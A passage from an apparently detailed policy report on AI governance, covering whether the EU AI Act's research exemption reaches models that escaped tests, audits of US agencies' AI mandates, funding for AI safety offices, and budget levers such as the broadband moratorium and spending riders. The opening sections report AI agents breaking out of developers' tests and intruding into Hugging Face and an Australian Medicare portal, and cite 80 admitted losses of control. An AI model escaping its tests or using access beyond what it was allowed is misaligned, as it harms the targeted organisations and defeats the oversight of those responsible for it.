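Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't cover these incidents, because Article 2 exempts research, testing and development work on a model before the developer puts it on the market. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for deliberate trials outside a laboratory, so an accidental escape may not count as such testing. On this reading, a company could lose control of an unreleased model during a test without violating the Act, however much damage the model did.

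The Commission could answer in at least two ways. It could say that the Hugging Face intrusion involved GPT-5.6 Sol as well as a more capable unreleased model. The exemption would be hard to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI had already put it on the European market. The Commission could also argue that Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, although the companies could reply that this duty begins only once a model is on the market.

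The dispute matters more than the size of any fine, because the worst known incidents of 2026 happened in tests. If the exemption applies, the EU has much the same gap as California, even though it counts more kinds of incident as serious. If it doesn't, the code of practice arguably gave OpenAI five days to report the Hugging Face intrusion as a serious cybersecurity breach. Parliament and the Council could settle the question for future cases by limiting the exemption to tests that stay inside the developer's own systems, but the Commission would have to propose the change first.

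Timing may also be a problem, because the Australian and Hugging Face breaches both happened before the Commission's power to fine began on 2 August, although the duties had applied since August 2025. The Commission would have a stronger case if it showed that weaknesses in the companies' testing continued after that date. The Act also lets it fine companies for incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request for information. California's attorney general has instead had to take his complaints about OpenAI's subpoena responses to court.

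### What brought the facts out

| Case | How the facts came out | Did an AI law require an incident report? | Public enforcement by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | A watchdog group read OpenAI's published documents | No, the dispute concerns a safety promise | None |
| Hugging Face | The victim detected the attack, then OpenAI identified its agents | Probably not in California, disputed in the EU | California sued under older laws |
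| Australian Medicare portal | The government and the press learned of it about three months later | Not to Australia | No known penalty |
| European inquiry | OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed breakouts from their tests | Disputed | The Commission asked questions and planned formal investigations |

No mandated incident report is known to have revealed anything in these cases. Voluntary disclosure revealed a good deal, but OpenAI couldn't have disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion until the victim told it. Journalists then reported warning signs that the company's first announcement had left out, and the attorneys general quoted them in their letter. A legislature that wants to learn about incidents should therefore protect voluntary disclosure, notification by victims and journalism, as well as require reports.

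Four cases are too few to estimate how often developers break the law, especially since OpenAI is involved in all of them. OpenAI may have more incidents than its competitors, or it may have looked harder for them and published more after July. The cases also include only incidents that somebody noticed, so a developer with poor monitoring might never appear in the record if its agents broke into systems that were just as poorly monitored.

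California's reporting system may also be working better than it looks from outside. According to the law firm O'Melveny, the Office of Emergency Services takes incident reports from the public as well as from developers, so Hugging Face could have filed one. These reports and large developers' regular summaries of the risks from internal use are confidential, so officials may have known about some problems before the press did.

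The office's first public summary is due in 2027. Even if it gives only the total number of reported incidents, that total would be useful to compare with the 80 losses of control that OpenAI admitted. A low total wouldn't prove that developers had hidden incidents, because most of those 80 probably weren't reportable under S.B. 53.

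## Audits of whether agencies carry out AI mandates

The frontier AI laws also assign duties to officials, such as California's yearly summary of incident reports. It is too early to judge how well states will carry out these duties, but US federal agencies have had AI duties since 2019. Laws and presidential orders have required them to write plans, list the AI systems they use, appoint responsible officials and report back. Academics and government auditors have checked compliance with many of these requirements and found that agencies often missed them or met them late.

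### Counting 45 requirements

Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, examined the AI in Government Act of 2020 and two executive orders that President Trump signed in 2019 and 2020. They read each text line by line and listed every requirement it placed on a federal body, such as "shall publish" or "shall review", 45 in total. In late 2022 they searched for public evidence that the responsible agency had met each one. Where the wording was ambiguous, they gave the agency the benefit of the doubt.

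Public records were enough to confirm that agencies had carried out 27% of the requirements and failed to carry out 16%, but not to determine the status of the other 58%. The share carried out could therefore be anywhere from 27% to 84%. Some of the unconfirmed duties, such as taking part in interagency bodies, may leave no public document.

Agencies did worst on the Act itself. Four of its requirements had deadlines, and agencies had met none of them. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, had until October 2021 to give other agencies guidance on buying and using AI. Six months later, those agencies were supposed to publish plans for following the guidance, but they couldn't because OMB hadn't issued it. Under the two executive orders, agencies completed tasks with deadlines more often than those without, though some were more than a year late.

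One order also required agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans for regulating AI. Lawrence and colleagues thought this covered 41 agencies, and they found plans from five. The health department's plan listed 11 relevant statutes and four planned regulatory actions, while the Energy Department had written "None" in every section. Nobody had published a list of the agencies that had to publish a plan, and the researchers asked for one without success. As with New York City's hiring law, some of the missing plans may therefore not have been violations.

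Lawrence and colleagues mainly blame unclear instructions and a shortage of staff, expertise and committed leaders. They cite an estimate that fewer than 2% of new machine-learning PhDs went into government in 2020. But they acknowledge that agencies may have expected Trump's successor to drop the second order, which Trump signed after losing the 2020 election, and that agencies may neglect any task far from their main work. The study can't separate these causes because it didn't compare well-staffed agencies with badly staffed ones. It also didn't check whether agencies miss deadlines just as often on subjects other than AI.

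### Lists of the government's own AI systems

The 2020 order also made agencies publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, and Congress wrote that requirement into law in 2022. Lawrence and colleagues looked for inventories from 220 agencies and found none for 168 of them. Many of these may not have used any AI, so the researchers narrowed the search to 49 agencies that an earlier survey had found using it, and 23 of those had no inventory. Published inventories also had gaps. The border agency left out the facial recognition system it uses on travellers, although it had built a public website about it.

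The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found a better record at the largest civilian agencies. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that 20 of 23 agencies had listed a total of about 1,200 current and planned AI uses, but only five of the 20 lists were complete. Ten of the 23 had met all the AI requirements that GAO checked. GAO made 35 recommendations, and agencies had carried out four of them 19 months later, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a September review of federal AI requirements.

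One of those four now means little. GAO had asked OMB for a public roadmap of its AI policy and accepted an executive order by President Biden instead, but Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Agencies usually carry out most of GAO's recommendations within about four years, so the number carried out will probably rise. However, OMB and the White House science office, which are responsible for much of the government-wide guidance, declined to meet the auditors for the 2025 review.

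The lists are also getting longer. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a July review of 11 agencies, found that the number of AI uses they reported rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024.

An agency can fail to report its AI uses for years without deciding to, as the Small Business Administration did. GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting*, published in May 2026, found that officials thought they had nothing to report for 2021 to 2023 because they had asked only their own technology office. They overlooked a machine-learning system meant to prevent fraud in pandemic loans. In 2024 the agency had an internal list of 21 uses and promised on its website to publish an inventory by December, but never did. Officials couldn't tell GAO why, because nobody had documented the decisions and the responsible staff had left.

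The SBA finally published an inventory in March 2026, while GAO was still auditing it. In another review that September, the agency's inspector general found that the list omitted a pilot project for detecting loan fraud, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The agency still had no finished AI strategy, and its AI governance board hadn't met.

Agencies can legally leave some systems off the public AI inventory. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March report on the tax service, counted 126 AI uses, of which 65 were too sensitive for public reporting or exempt from it. Omissions by the immigration enforcement agency, ICE, are harder to explain. Lawfare reports that, according to records from a lawsuit, ICE ran about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public inventory showed 23. A reader of the inventory can't tell a legal exemption from an accidental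 omission. Congress could fix this at little cost by requiring each agency to publish how many uses it has withheld for each reason.

Congress will also have to decide whether to keep the inventories. The 2022 law requires them only through 2027. After that, they will depend on OMB's guidance, which a president can change without Congress's approval.

### A deadline with a consequence

An April 2025 OMB memo set stricter rules for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to test and monitor these systems, train staff and offer appeals, among other safeguards. They had to stop using any system that lacked these safeguards, unless they granted it a waiver.

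FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes how 28 agencies responded to the deadline. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the safeguard fields for 90 systems and retired four others or moved them back to development. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended every AI use that didn't comply. But the departments of Justice, Transportation, Health, Homeland Security and Commerce, which houses CAISI, had posted no update.

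Other agencies avoided the rules by reclassifying their AI tools. The Energy Department decided that two Microsoft Copilot tools weren't high-impact after all, which may well be right, since office software is rarely used to decide anyone's rights. Some of the changes at Homeland Security, which posted its update in July, are harder to defend. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the border agency downgraded an identity app for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted the safeguards it had previously described. ICE moved its licence-plate reader back to "pilot" status, which can exempt a system from the safeguards, although the tool had been operational since September 2025.

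The Small Business Administration likewise told its inspector general that its pilot fraud-detection model wasn't high-impact, even though it might flag people's loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed. Like employers under New York City's hiring law, these agencies decide for themselves whether the strictest rules apply. A better rule would require agencies to publish a reason each time they exempt a system from the strictest rules, and would let an official outside the agency overrule the exemption.

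### Europe's postponement

When an American agency misses one of these deadlines, the delay mostly affects the government's own work, but missed deadlines in the European Union also delayed companies' duties. The AI Act gave member states until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce it, and many missed the date. The European standards bodies also missed the Commission's April 2025 deadline for technical standards, which were meant to show makers of "high-risk" AI, such as software that ranks job applicants, how to comply.

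In November 2025 the Commission cited both delays when it proposed to postpone the high-risk duties. Parliament and the Council agreed, and the resulting Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties would have begun. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes it as the first formal set of amendments to the Act.

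The duties for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment, education, migration and biometrics, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into products that have their own safety rules, the start date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* sets out the new timetable.

The duties for frontier models had already begun in August 2025, and the postponement did not affect them. They needed less preparation because the Commission enforces them itself and their start did not depend on 27 governments. The code of practice for these models was published more than two months late, but still before the duties began.

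The Commission originally wanted the high-risk duties to begin once it confirmed that the standards were ready, and no later than the new dates. Fixed dates are easier for companies to plan around, but if the standards are late again, lawmakers will face the same choice in 2027. The Act already lets the Commission write substitute specifications when standards are late. Lawmakers could have given it a deadline for doing so, which would have weakened the case for a postponement.

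### Duties that the public can't enforce

An agency may meet all its duties and still leave the people affected by its AI with no way to object. In *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) propose four questions about any AI policy: who is affected, what harm the government tracks, where a person can complain, and who has the authority to correct a mistake. They read 49 documents from 19 states, 31 of them from North Carolina, and interviewed nine members of that state's AI council.

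North Carolina has made more progress on tracking its AI than on letting people challenge it.

| What the state's documents call for | Legal force in September 2026 | What an affected person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies list and audit their AI systems | In effect | Nothing specific to AI |
| Agencies notify people whom AI may affect | In effect, but creates no enforceable right | Nothing specific to AI if the agency stays silent |
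| A public feedback channel by December 2026 | Recommendation | Comment, with no right to a correction |
| Disclosure of AI use in benefits decisions by March 2027 | Recommendation | Use the ordinary benefits appeal |
| An AI liaison in each cabinet agency by December 2027 | Recommendation | Possibly raise a problem with the liaison |

The state's July 2026 roadmap gives each of its 25 recommendations an owner and a date, which is more than many federal mandates have. But for the state's own AI systems, Gaikwad and colleagues found no law, budget line or contract clause in the roadmap that would turn a recommendation into a right. One council member also said that the roadmap contains recommendations, while the mandates are in the budget.

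A person denied public assistance in North Carolina can already appeal to a county hearing, then a state hearing, and then a court. These appeals may correct many errors, whatever caused them. But a person who doesn't know that software played a part in the decision has little reason to question the software.

A 2024 federal memo required agencies to notify people about certain uses of AI and let them opt out. Its 2025 replacement dropped both duties but kept appeals and human oversight. The inventories began in 2020 and have continued under every president since. The study covers one state in detail and examines only written commitments, so it can't show how agencies treat people in practice. An agency may also honour a duty that nobody can enforce in court, especially if a superior insists on it.

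### What the completed mandates had in common

Agencies did best when the law told one named body to deliver one clear product. The General Services Administration set up the centre of expertise on AI that the law required, and the Commerce Department published its required plan for AI technical standards in 2019. But few of the plans for regulating AI appeared when nobody had specified which agencies had to write one. Even a named body can fail to deliver. The federal personnel office had clear orders to create a job category for AI specialists by July 2022, but GAO found that it still hadn't done so in May 2024.

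Deadlines seem to help, particularly when missing one has a consequence. Several agencies acted because they would otherwise have had to switch systems off in April 2026, although this also gave them a reason to relabel systems. Agencies also did fairly well with a September 2025 deadline for compliance plans and AI strategies, which carried no such threat. FedScoop (2025) found roughly 20 plans and 14 strategies across 22 agencies.

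The evidence on staffing is weaker because it comes mostly from officials themselves. Some told GAO in 2026 that they struggled to get data scientists to assess contractors' proposals, and a North Carolina council member said the state had set the pace of some commitments by what its staff could manage. These accounts are plausible, but an agency that has neglected a duty has an interest in blaming a lack of staff or money.

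Requirements to publish seem to work better than requirements to act internally, partly because researchers who rely on public documents can confirm that an agency published an inventory but not that it carried out a private review. Publication also has a real advantage, because outsiders can compare the document with other records, as happened with ICE's missing tools.

Repeated audits also appear to work, though slowly. After Lawrence and colleagues released their early findings in December 2022, at least eight agencies posted an inventory or an explanation. Congress made inventories a legal requirement that same month, so the change can't all be credited to the study. One of the eight, the Small Business Administration, apparently stated that it had nothing to list. A later GAO audit showed that this was wrong.

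An auditor can do little when an agency won't cooperate. GAO spent 18 months examining how six agencies protected their data from the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team. Four gave incomplete information, and the other two, the Small Business Administration and Veterans Affairs, didn't engage (FedScoop, *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices*, 2026). Two agencies challenged GAO's authority to investigate (DiMolfetta, *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*, 2026).

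Congress can then turn the auditor's recommendations into law. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report on the Pentagon, GAO asks Congress to consider doing so for earlier recommendations on military AI. A U.S. House bill would order the Small Business Administration to carry out GAO's May recommendations and submit a plan within 45 days. This would add a deadline and make the agency's chief information officer responsible. But the agency has already neglected one AI law, so a second will probably achieve little unless the committees ask to see the plan as soon as the deadline passes.

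These features tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell which matters most. A task that one office can finish by publishing one document is also easier than changing how a whole department works.

### Whether auditors only count paperwork

A fair criticism is that most of these audits check documents rather than results. An Energy Department plan that said "None" in every section still counted as published. In February 2026 GAO found that Homeland Security's inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). The inventory includes Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration officers use to identify people from photographs of their faces. The entry states that "sufficient monitoring protocols have been established" for harm to privacy and civil rights, but it gives no findings from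 that monitoring and no error rate. ICE's entry also states that the agency doesn't test or evaluate the matching models itself.

The objection is much weaker for inventories than for safeguards. An inventory is meant to tell people which systems the government uses, so a missing or incomplete one is itself a failure. But a completed form is poor evidence that a safeguard serves its purpose of preventing harm.

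Some of the paperwork may have led agencies to stop using AI systems. Besides the systems that Veterans Affairs withdrew, Homeland Security retired a tool that ICE had used since 2019 to score how likely immigrants were to abscond. The department gave no reason, and it may instead have retired the tool because of poor performance or changed priorities.

Auditors can also ask agencies directly how they manage AI. For its October 2026 report, GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI use each. Four respondents said none of the requirements for their system matched the department's principles for responsible AI, and three weren't sure whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Ten selected cases can't represent the 378 AI uses the Pentagon had reported by February, but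 the answers reveal gaps that auditors could miss if they only checked whether forms were complete.

Legislatures could make paperwork more informative by requiring agencies to include results. The entry for a face-matching app could include how often it identified the wrong person, and the entry for a benefits system could include how many people appealed and how many won. Auditors could then recheck a sample of the figures, much as the New York State Comptroller's staff did with employers' bias audits.

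## Budget records: money as a tool

Agencies that neglected their AI duties often blamed a lack of staff or money. In the United States, Congress decides how much of each they can have. It can also forbid an agency to spend money on something, or pay states to change their laws. Since 2025, lawmakers have tried or proposed all three for AI, with modest results.

### From authorisation to spending

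A US federal programme usually needs two laws. An authorisation sets it up and often caps its yearly funding. An appropriation provides the money, though Congress may appropriate less than the cap or nothing. The president sends Congress a budget request, committees in each chamber draft spending bills, and both chambers must pass the same text. After the president signs the bill, the Office of Management and Budget releases the money in instalments, and the agency commits it by hiring people or signing contracts. Lawmakers can add money, cut it or attach conditions in committee, on the floor or in the final talks between the chambers.

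In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously to authorise $20 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2032. Congress had appropriated up to $10 million for 2026. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill only authorises spending, so CAISI would not receive either sum until the appropriations committees agreed to provide it.

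Small differences in wording also affect how much money an office is guaranteed. The statement that accompanied the 2026 spending act, which Federal Budget IQ quotes, set aside "no less than" $55 million for AI work at CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). But it gave CAISI "up to" $10 million of that, so NIST could have spent far less on the centre and still followed the instruction. Such statements are also generally not binding. Lawmakers who want to guarantee an office's budget need to write a minimum into the act itself.

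Congress often funds agencies late. The fiscal year starts on 1 October, but the 2026 act that funds NIST became law on 23 January, after votes of 397 to 28 in the House and 82 to 15 in the Senate. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its 2027 draft on 12 November, six weeks into fiscal 2027. During such gaps, Congress usually passes a stopgap law that holds agencies near their old budgets and restricts new projects, which is a problem for an AI office that needs to grow quickly.

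In Britain, only ministers can propose spending, and the House of Commons hardly ever changes the amounts they propose. The European Commission drafts the EU's yearly budget, and the European Parliament and the Council can both amend it.

### Three offices and their duties

CAISI has a much smaller budget than its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts CAISI's 2026 budget at $11 million. DSIT, the British science ministry, allocated £66 million (nearly $90 million) to the institute for 2025/26. According to DSIT's annual report, the institute has grown to over 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models.

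The EU's AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that the Commission gave these figures when a member of the European Parliament asked whether it had the technical capacity to enforce the rules on advanced models.

| | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
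| Yearly funding | $11 million in 2026, with $28 million requested for 2027 | £66 million in 2025/26 | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Staff | No headcount in NIST's budget briefing | Over 100 technical staff | Over 140, including over 40 on AI safety |
| Main duties | Test commercial models, study Chinese ones and assess AI progress | Test models before release, carry out and fund research, advise ministers | Enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models |
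| Can it fine developers? | No | No | The Commission can, through the Office |
| Legal basis | Executive choice | Executive choice | Commission decision, with enforcement duties in the AI Act |

CAISI's $11 million would cover 30 testers if each cost $300,000 a year in pay and overheads, and computing cost $2 million. Those 30 people would have to test models for cyber, chemical and biological threats and analyse leading Chinese models. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, the House draft by Obernolte and Trahan (2026), would add licensing independent verification organisations to that work. In the delegation model, an office that can't reduce lawmakers' uncertainty is worse than a fixed rule. CAISI could become such an office if Congress gave it the new duties without expanding it.

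The Trump administration's 2027 request would raise CAISI's budget to $28 million, which is still less than a third of the British budget. The same request would cut NIST as a whole by 28%, excluding projects that individual lawmakers requested. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had told Obernolte in January that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop reported. IFP, a think tank that wants a much larger centre, points out that the executive could also move existing NIST money to CAISI or draw on a Commerce Department reserve fund.

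Congress provides far more money for restricting AI models than for evaluating them. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would give $414.2 million to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, including those the department used against Anthropic in June. That is nearly 38 times the 2026 budget of CAISI, the office with the model testers. The ratio exaggerates the imbalance because the bureau also controls many exports unrelated to AI.

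The EU AI Office has the heaviest legal duties of the three. Epoch AI's May 2026 estimates imply that about 18 models exceed the EU's compute threshold, which leaves roughly two safety staff for each. The same unit may soon have to support investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

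A legislature that raises an AI office's budget may also need to relax the office's hiring and pay rules. The EU AI Office still lacked a head for its safety unit and a lead scientific adviser when it had about 125 staff, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Obernolte proposed removing a limit on how many technical experts CAISI could hire, but withdrew that amendment too.

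### An office without a statute

CAISI exists because successive administrations wanted it. The Biden administration set it up as the AI Safety Institute, and Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, gave it a new name and mission in 2025. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* described the new centre as "pro-innovation". Congress passed no law to make the change, and a later secretary could close the centre without one.

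NIST (2026) lists five areas of focus for CAISI. Two are about getting people at home and abroad to adopt American AI, and one is about tracking competition with China. The other two concern secure deployment and protecting American AI from adversaries. If Congress doubled CAISI's budget to guard against catastrophic accidents, the centre could spend the increase on promoting exports instead.

The House committee's bill would write the centre and its functions into law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. It also provides for a possible study of whether the centre should become a separate agency, with recommendations on its funding and powers (House Science Committee, 2026). But a statute alone doesn't provide money or political support. The British institute also has no founding statute, yet its budget is about eight times CAISI's because ministers want it to be. A statute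 is most useful when the executive loses interest, because officials would then be breaking the law if they dropped the centre's duties.

### The broadband moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state and local laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. The ban exempted some laws, such as those that make AI easier to deploy and general laws that treat AI like comparable technology. Republicans had put it in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending bill, because that bill could pass the Senate through a procedure called reconciliation. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, but a reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority.

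The Senate's Byrd rule limits this shortcut by letting any senator object to a provision that doesn't change federal spending or revenue, or whose budget effect is "merely incidental" to its policy. Keeping such a provision takes 60 votes. The House text was vulnerable because a ban on enforcing state laws costs the Treasury nothing.

Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a funding condition. States that wanted certain funds from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD) would have to stop enforcing their AI laws. Congress had created BEAD in 2021 with $42.45 billion to connect homes without fast internet.

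The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, first accepted the condition, then asked Cruz to make clear that it applied only to $500 million of new money. Democrats argued that the revised text could still endanger a state's existing grant. If only the new money was at stake, the incentive was weak. Split evenly among the 56 states and territories in the programme, it came to about $9 million each, which a large state could easily give up to keep its AI laws. The full programme was 85 times larger, but threatening to withhold all of it would have been harder to get past the Byrd rule and more vulnerable under the coercion test for federal grants.

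Cruz then negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican whose state protects musicians from AI imitations. It would have shortened the pause to five years and exempted some laws on child safety and people's likenesses, provided they didn't burden AI unduly. Blackburn abandoned the deal within about a day and proposed removing the whole provision. Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, opposed.

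The margin overstates the opposition to preemption. Cruz himself voted to remove the provision once it was clearly going to fail. The vote shows that senators wouldn't keep this version in this bill, but not how many would accept preemption paired with federal safety rules.

### Trying again without Congress

Trump's executive order of December 2025 used the same broadband programme. In June 2025 the administration had rewritten the grant rules to make states choose cheaper ways to connect homes, which left over about $21 billion of the original money. The order told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws. States with such laws would be ineligible for these leftover "non-deployment" funds "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", as Telecompetitor quotes it.

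The closing qualification could defeat the threat, because Congress had attached no AI condition when it created the programme. The government could cite the department's general power over how states use their grants, but courts are sceptical of conditions that an agency adds on its own, and the Senate had just rejected a similar one.

The department's procedure was also open to challenge. GAO concluded in December 2025 that the earlier rewrite of the broadband rules was a formal rule, which the department should have sent to Congress before it took effect. Cooley's *GAO Opinion Complicates NTIA’s BEAD ‘Benefit of the Bargain’ Rule* (2025) warned that this put some states' awards at risk of legal challenge. A new notice about AI laws could face the same objection.

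The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department office that runs the programme, was due to issue the guidance on 11 March 2026. Five days earlier, it postponed the guidance to review comments and meet state officials, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). In June, NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, told a House subcommittee to expect guidance "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026).

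On 3 September NTIA announced that some of the $21 billion would go to homes and businesses that still had no service. The next day it said more guidance wasn't coming right away (Neenan, 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). At the end of the month states were still waiting to learn how they could use the rest, and senators from both parties pressed the agency for an answer (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*).

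No state appears to have lost broadband money over an AI law by early November. Illinois passed its frontier law in July despite the threat, and had its main broadband plan approved by early September. The uncertainty may still have discouraged smaller states that were considering AI bills, since they couldn't tell what a law would cost them, but nobody seems to have measured that effect.

The dispute with California shows how conditions can pressure a state that needs the money. Advocacy groups urged the state to refuse $1.4 billion in broadband funding because they feared the terms would displace state regulations. California took the money in November but said it would keep enforcing its rules on net neutrality and on phone companies' duty to serve everyone, according to Neenan (2026), in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*. NTIA did not change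 its position. If courts accept its terms, a future administration will have a model for attaching AI conditions to a grant that a state can't easily refuse.

### Forbidding an agency to spend

Most riders begin with some version of "none of the funds made available by this Act may be used to". This wording fits House rules, which restrict new legislation in spending bills but allow limits on how agencies use the money. A rider normally covers only the money in its own act and lapses with it, so lawmakers have to renew it each year.

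In January 2026 the Democrat Maxine Waters proposed a spending rider on AI. *Amendment to the Financial Services and General Government and National Security* (Waters, 2026) would have barred the use of money from that appropriations act "to preempt State law with respect to the regulation of artificial intelligence". The act funds the White House, the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission, all of which had a part in Trump's order against state AI laws. But a different act funds the Justice Department, which sues states, and the Commerce Department, which controls the broadband grants, so the rider would not have restricted either department. To stop the whole campaign against state AI laws, a rider would have to appear in both acts or cover money from "this or any other Act".

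Other proposals concern the government's own AI. In May 2026, Republican Paul Gosar and Democrat James Walkinshaw offered separate amendments to the 2027 Veterans Affairs funding bill. The amendments in that debate included limits on AI tools that make decisions or lack the department's approval, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose to establish AI guardrails for VA in FY27 funding* (2026). Such limits could be stricter than OMB's rules for high-impact AI, because the department couldn't waive them without Congress's permission.

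Riders can also influence companies by limiting which ones the government buys from. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* notes a standing ban on contracts with companies that have unpaid federal taxes or a felony conviction. Congress could use a similar rider to stop agencies from buying models from a developer that hasn't passed an independent audit, though developers with few government customers could ignore it.

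Appropriators often ask for information instead of forbidding anything. In the statements that accompanied the 2026 spending package, they told the Federal Communications Commission to brief Congress on AI-generated robocalls within 60 days. They also gave the Treasury 270 days to report on its use of AI in sanctions and anti-money-laundering work, according to Akin Gump's *Congress Enacts AI Provisions in Five-Bill Spending Package*. These requests cost little, but audits of earlier AI mandates suggest that some agencies will answer late.

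The law gives some support to the prediction that agencies obey spending bans better than orders to act. Officials who knowingly spend money that Congress has denied them can face criminal penalties. In *United States v. McIntosh* (2016), a case about the marijuana rider, the Ninth Circuit held that defendants who had fully complied with their state's medical marijuana law could ask a court to stop the Justice Department from spending money to prosecute them. The ruling let people with a personal stake enforce the ban, although the department had first argued for a much narrower reading of it.

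Spending bans can fail when the executive believes they are unconstitutional. In 2011 Congress barred the White House science office from using its funds for bilateral work with China. The office met Chinese officials anyway, after the Justice Department advised that Congress couldn't restrict the president's diplomacy. GAO found that the office had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on the meetings, but nobody was prosecuted. A rider barring AI talks with China would invite the same defence, but one on domestic AI rules would be much harder to ignore.

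### When the executive won't spend

President Richard Nixon refused to spend billions of dollars that Congress had appropriated, and Congress responded with the Impoundment Control Act of 1974. A president who wants to cancel funding must now ask Congress to rescind it. The executive can withhold the money for 45 days while Congress is in session, but must then release it unless Congress passes a law canceling it. The president can also defer spending within the fiscal year to save money or prepare for contingencies, but not because of a policy disagreement. In *Train v. City of New York* (1975), the Supreme Court separately held that Nixon's officials had to distribute to the states the full sums that a clean-water law provided.

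The 45-day rule has a weakness at the end of the fiscal year, when much unspent money expires. In late August 2025 Trump asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid, too late for the 45 days to run out before 30 September. GAO considers such "pocket rescissions" illegal because they let a president cancel money without Congress's agreement. Aid groups sued, and a district judge ordered the administration to commit the money. On 26 September the Supreme Court blocked that order for about $4 billion, with three justices dissenting. The majority thought the 1974 act probably barred the groups from bringing this kind of suit. The decision was preliminary and didn't declare pocket rescissions lawful, but the money expired four days later.

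If private groups can't sue, enforcement depends largely on the head of GAO, who can sue under the act. GAO has done so only once, in 1975, and the case ended without a ruling on the merits after the government released the money. In 2025 GAO found several violations, including withheld funds for medical research and the Head Start preschool programme, but its findings don't release any money by themselves.

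States have had more success getting withheld money released when a law entitles them to a set share. In June 2025 a federal judge ordered the Transportation Department to stop withholding electric-vehicle charging money from 14 states, because Congress had written a formula for distributing it. An AI grant to states would be safer with a similar formula than with a clause letting an agency choose who gets the money.

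Congress can also agree to cancel funding. In July 2025 it rescinded about $9 billion for foreign aid and public broadcasting, with only Republican votes. A rescission bill under the 1974 act can't be filibustered, so 51 senators, or 50 and the vice president, can undo a spending deal that needed 60. A minority party that trades its votes for a larger AI safety budget therefore can't be sure the increase will last.

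A president who disliked CAISI could deprive it of money and staff even if Congress appropriated the full $28 million. The administration could delay approval of NIST's spending plan, leave posts empty or assign the testers to other work. GAO accepts ordinary delays in carrying out a programme, and outsiders would struggle to prove that a delay was deliberate. NTIA could likewise argue that it held back the broadband money because it was still writing the rules. A pocket rescission would be less effective against CAISI than it was against foreign aid, because NIST's research money usually stays available until spent.

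One 2026 spending act requires agencies to report how much of each appropriation they have committed within 45 days of the end of each quarter, according to the Congressional Record (2026). Quarterly figures for CAISI would let a committee see in February that the centre had committed almost nothing since October, while there was still time to intervene. An amendment proposed in 2025 would have gone further by suspending the president's rescission and deferral powers for that year's money. But the sections it would have suspended, as listed in the Congressional Record, include the one that lets GAO sue, so it might also have removed the main way to enforce the Impoundment Control Act.

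## Case studies of hearings, subpoenas and oversight of the executive

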